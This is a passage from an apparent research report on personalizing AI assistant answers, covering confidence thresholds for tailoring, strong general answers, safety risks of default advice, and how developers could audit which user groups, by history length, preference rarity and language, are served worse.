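A system that remains unsure after asking or borrowing can give an answer that suits most people. Suppose a tailored answer improves on the general one by $G$ points if the system has guessed the user's preference correctly, and is worse by $L$ points if it has not. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the tailored answer is better on average only when

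$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the back-pain example, a technical answer might gain 10 points with a technical reader but lose 30 with a practical one who can't follow it. The system should therefore give the technical answer only above a threshold of 75% confidence that the reader is technical. After the newcomer says yes to medical terms, the system is only 66% sure, so it should give the general answer or ask again. A second, equally informative reply would raise its confidence to 90%, which justifies the technical answer.

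Numerical estimates can move gradually from the population average towards the individual, but some choices, such as which language to reply in, are all or nothing. A reply in Korean is no use to someone who cannot read it. Training on reply language raised the average pass rate but led to worse choices for some fluent bilinguals.

The general answer has to be good. In Bose and colleagues' tests, answers that assumed average preferences achieved about three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the user would have brought over answers that ignored preferences. For back pain, a strong general answer might give plain steps first and put the clinical detail in a clearly marked section below. The therapist would have to scroll for a few seconds, but the system wouldn't have to classify either reader correctly.

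Feng and colleagues found that telling a model to consider whether a preference applies is not enough to make it fall back to its default behavior. Having the software leave doubtful notes out of the prompt is safer. But PersistBench showed that a strict filter also removes relevant notes, so the threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

A general answer can itself be dangerous. Suppose one in 50 people who ask about weight loss has had an eating disorder, and ordinary advice does them 100 points of harm. Giving everyone that advice then does an average of two points of harm per conversation. A short health question that causes each user one point of annoyance is worth asking, even though 49 of 50 people don't need it.

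### How a developer could check who is served worse

To test whether any of these remedies works, a developer has to compare the system with what the same person would get without personalization. Li and colleagues' test is a useful model. Each participant would make a real request and see three unlabeled answers in random order: one written without their record, one from the full system, and one written with everything they say they want. The difference between the first two is the personalization gain, and the third shows how much improvement was possible.

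The unpersonalized answer must be the best general answer the company can produce. In the tests of CAPE, reinforcement learning scored well against a generic answer (68.5%) but did seven points worse than asking users nothing and assuming they had average preferences. A developer who used only the generic answer as a baseline would have missed this and approved the system.

The developer should then report the results by history length, rarity of preferences and language:

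| Comparison | How to form the groups | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| History length | Recruit real newcomers, and also test long-time users with shortened records | Missing information from differences between new and regular users |
| Rarity of preferences | Have everyone judge the same set of answer pairs, and count how often each person disagrees with the majority | Unusual tastes from short histories |
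| Language | Have bilingual people make the same requests in both languages, with the same memory | A weaker model from weaker use of memory |

The first comparison should separate newcomers who have imported a history from those who have none. The second should exclude people who often contradict themselves, since random choices also disagree with the majority. The comparisons should also cover combinations of groups, because separate results for all newcomers and all Swahili speakers would not show how the system serves newcomers who write in Swahili.

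People should do most of the judging. Automatic graders preferred answers with memory far more often than ChatGPT users did, so they could hide the losses the audit is meant to find. But human judgments are noisy, and the audit needs many of them. Reliably distinguishing a 55% preference for the personalized answer from an even split takes about 780 judgments per group. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices about as often as they would if each judgment matched their settled preference only 80% of the time. At that rate, a true 55% appears as 53%, and the audit needs about 2,200 judgments per group. Three history lengths, two levels of rarity and three languages make 18 groups, which need roughly 39,000 judgments in total. A large company could collect that many, but most outside researchers could not.

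The results should include the worst group's gain and the share of people who repeatedly preferred the unpersonalized answer, because an average can rise while both get worse. If personalization hurts a group, the developer can switch it off for that group while looking for the cause.

European regulators could ask for such evidence. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function now faces risk assessments, independent audits and data-access rules. The law does not require comparing users by history length, so OpenAI, its auditors or the Commission would have to choose to do so.

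### Which remedy suits which users

| Remedy | Users it helps most | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen by CAPE | New users with fairly common preferences | Up to five questions, and full profiles from earlier users | About five points better than asking nothing, with simulated users |
| Comparisons chosen by UserAlign | New or atypical users, if the pool contains a suitable answer | Five or more comparisons for every request | 79% to 86% win rates on food, with real people |
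| Prior from past users | New users who resemble earlier ones | Data on similar choices | Most accurate starting point in seven surveys |
| Prior from a language model | The first few dozen users of a new product | One model call per user, and a risk of stereotyping | Worth a survey of about six to 40 people on a measure that penalizes misplaced confidence, but at most about six on plain accuracy in every survey except the one on beer |
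| Memory import | Experienced users who switch assistants | A few minutes, and a second company that holds the data | Companies' own descriptions, without measurements of answer quality |
| Strong general answer | Users with sparse histories and common preferences | Less tailoring, and danger for some vulnerable people | About three quarters of the possible improvement in CAPE's tests |
| Training that protects rare preferences, such as PAFO | Atypical users who have a history | Retraining, and labels for minority users | Higher accuracy for simulated minorities, with much of the gap left |
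| Training on reply language | People who mix languages | Retraining, and worse replies for some fluent bilinguals | Pass rates up from about 64% to 86%, with simulated users |
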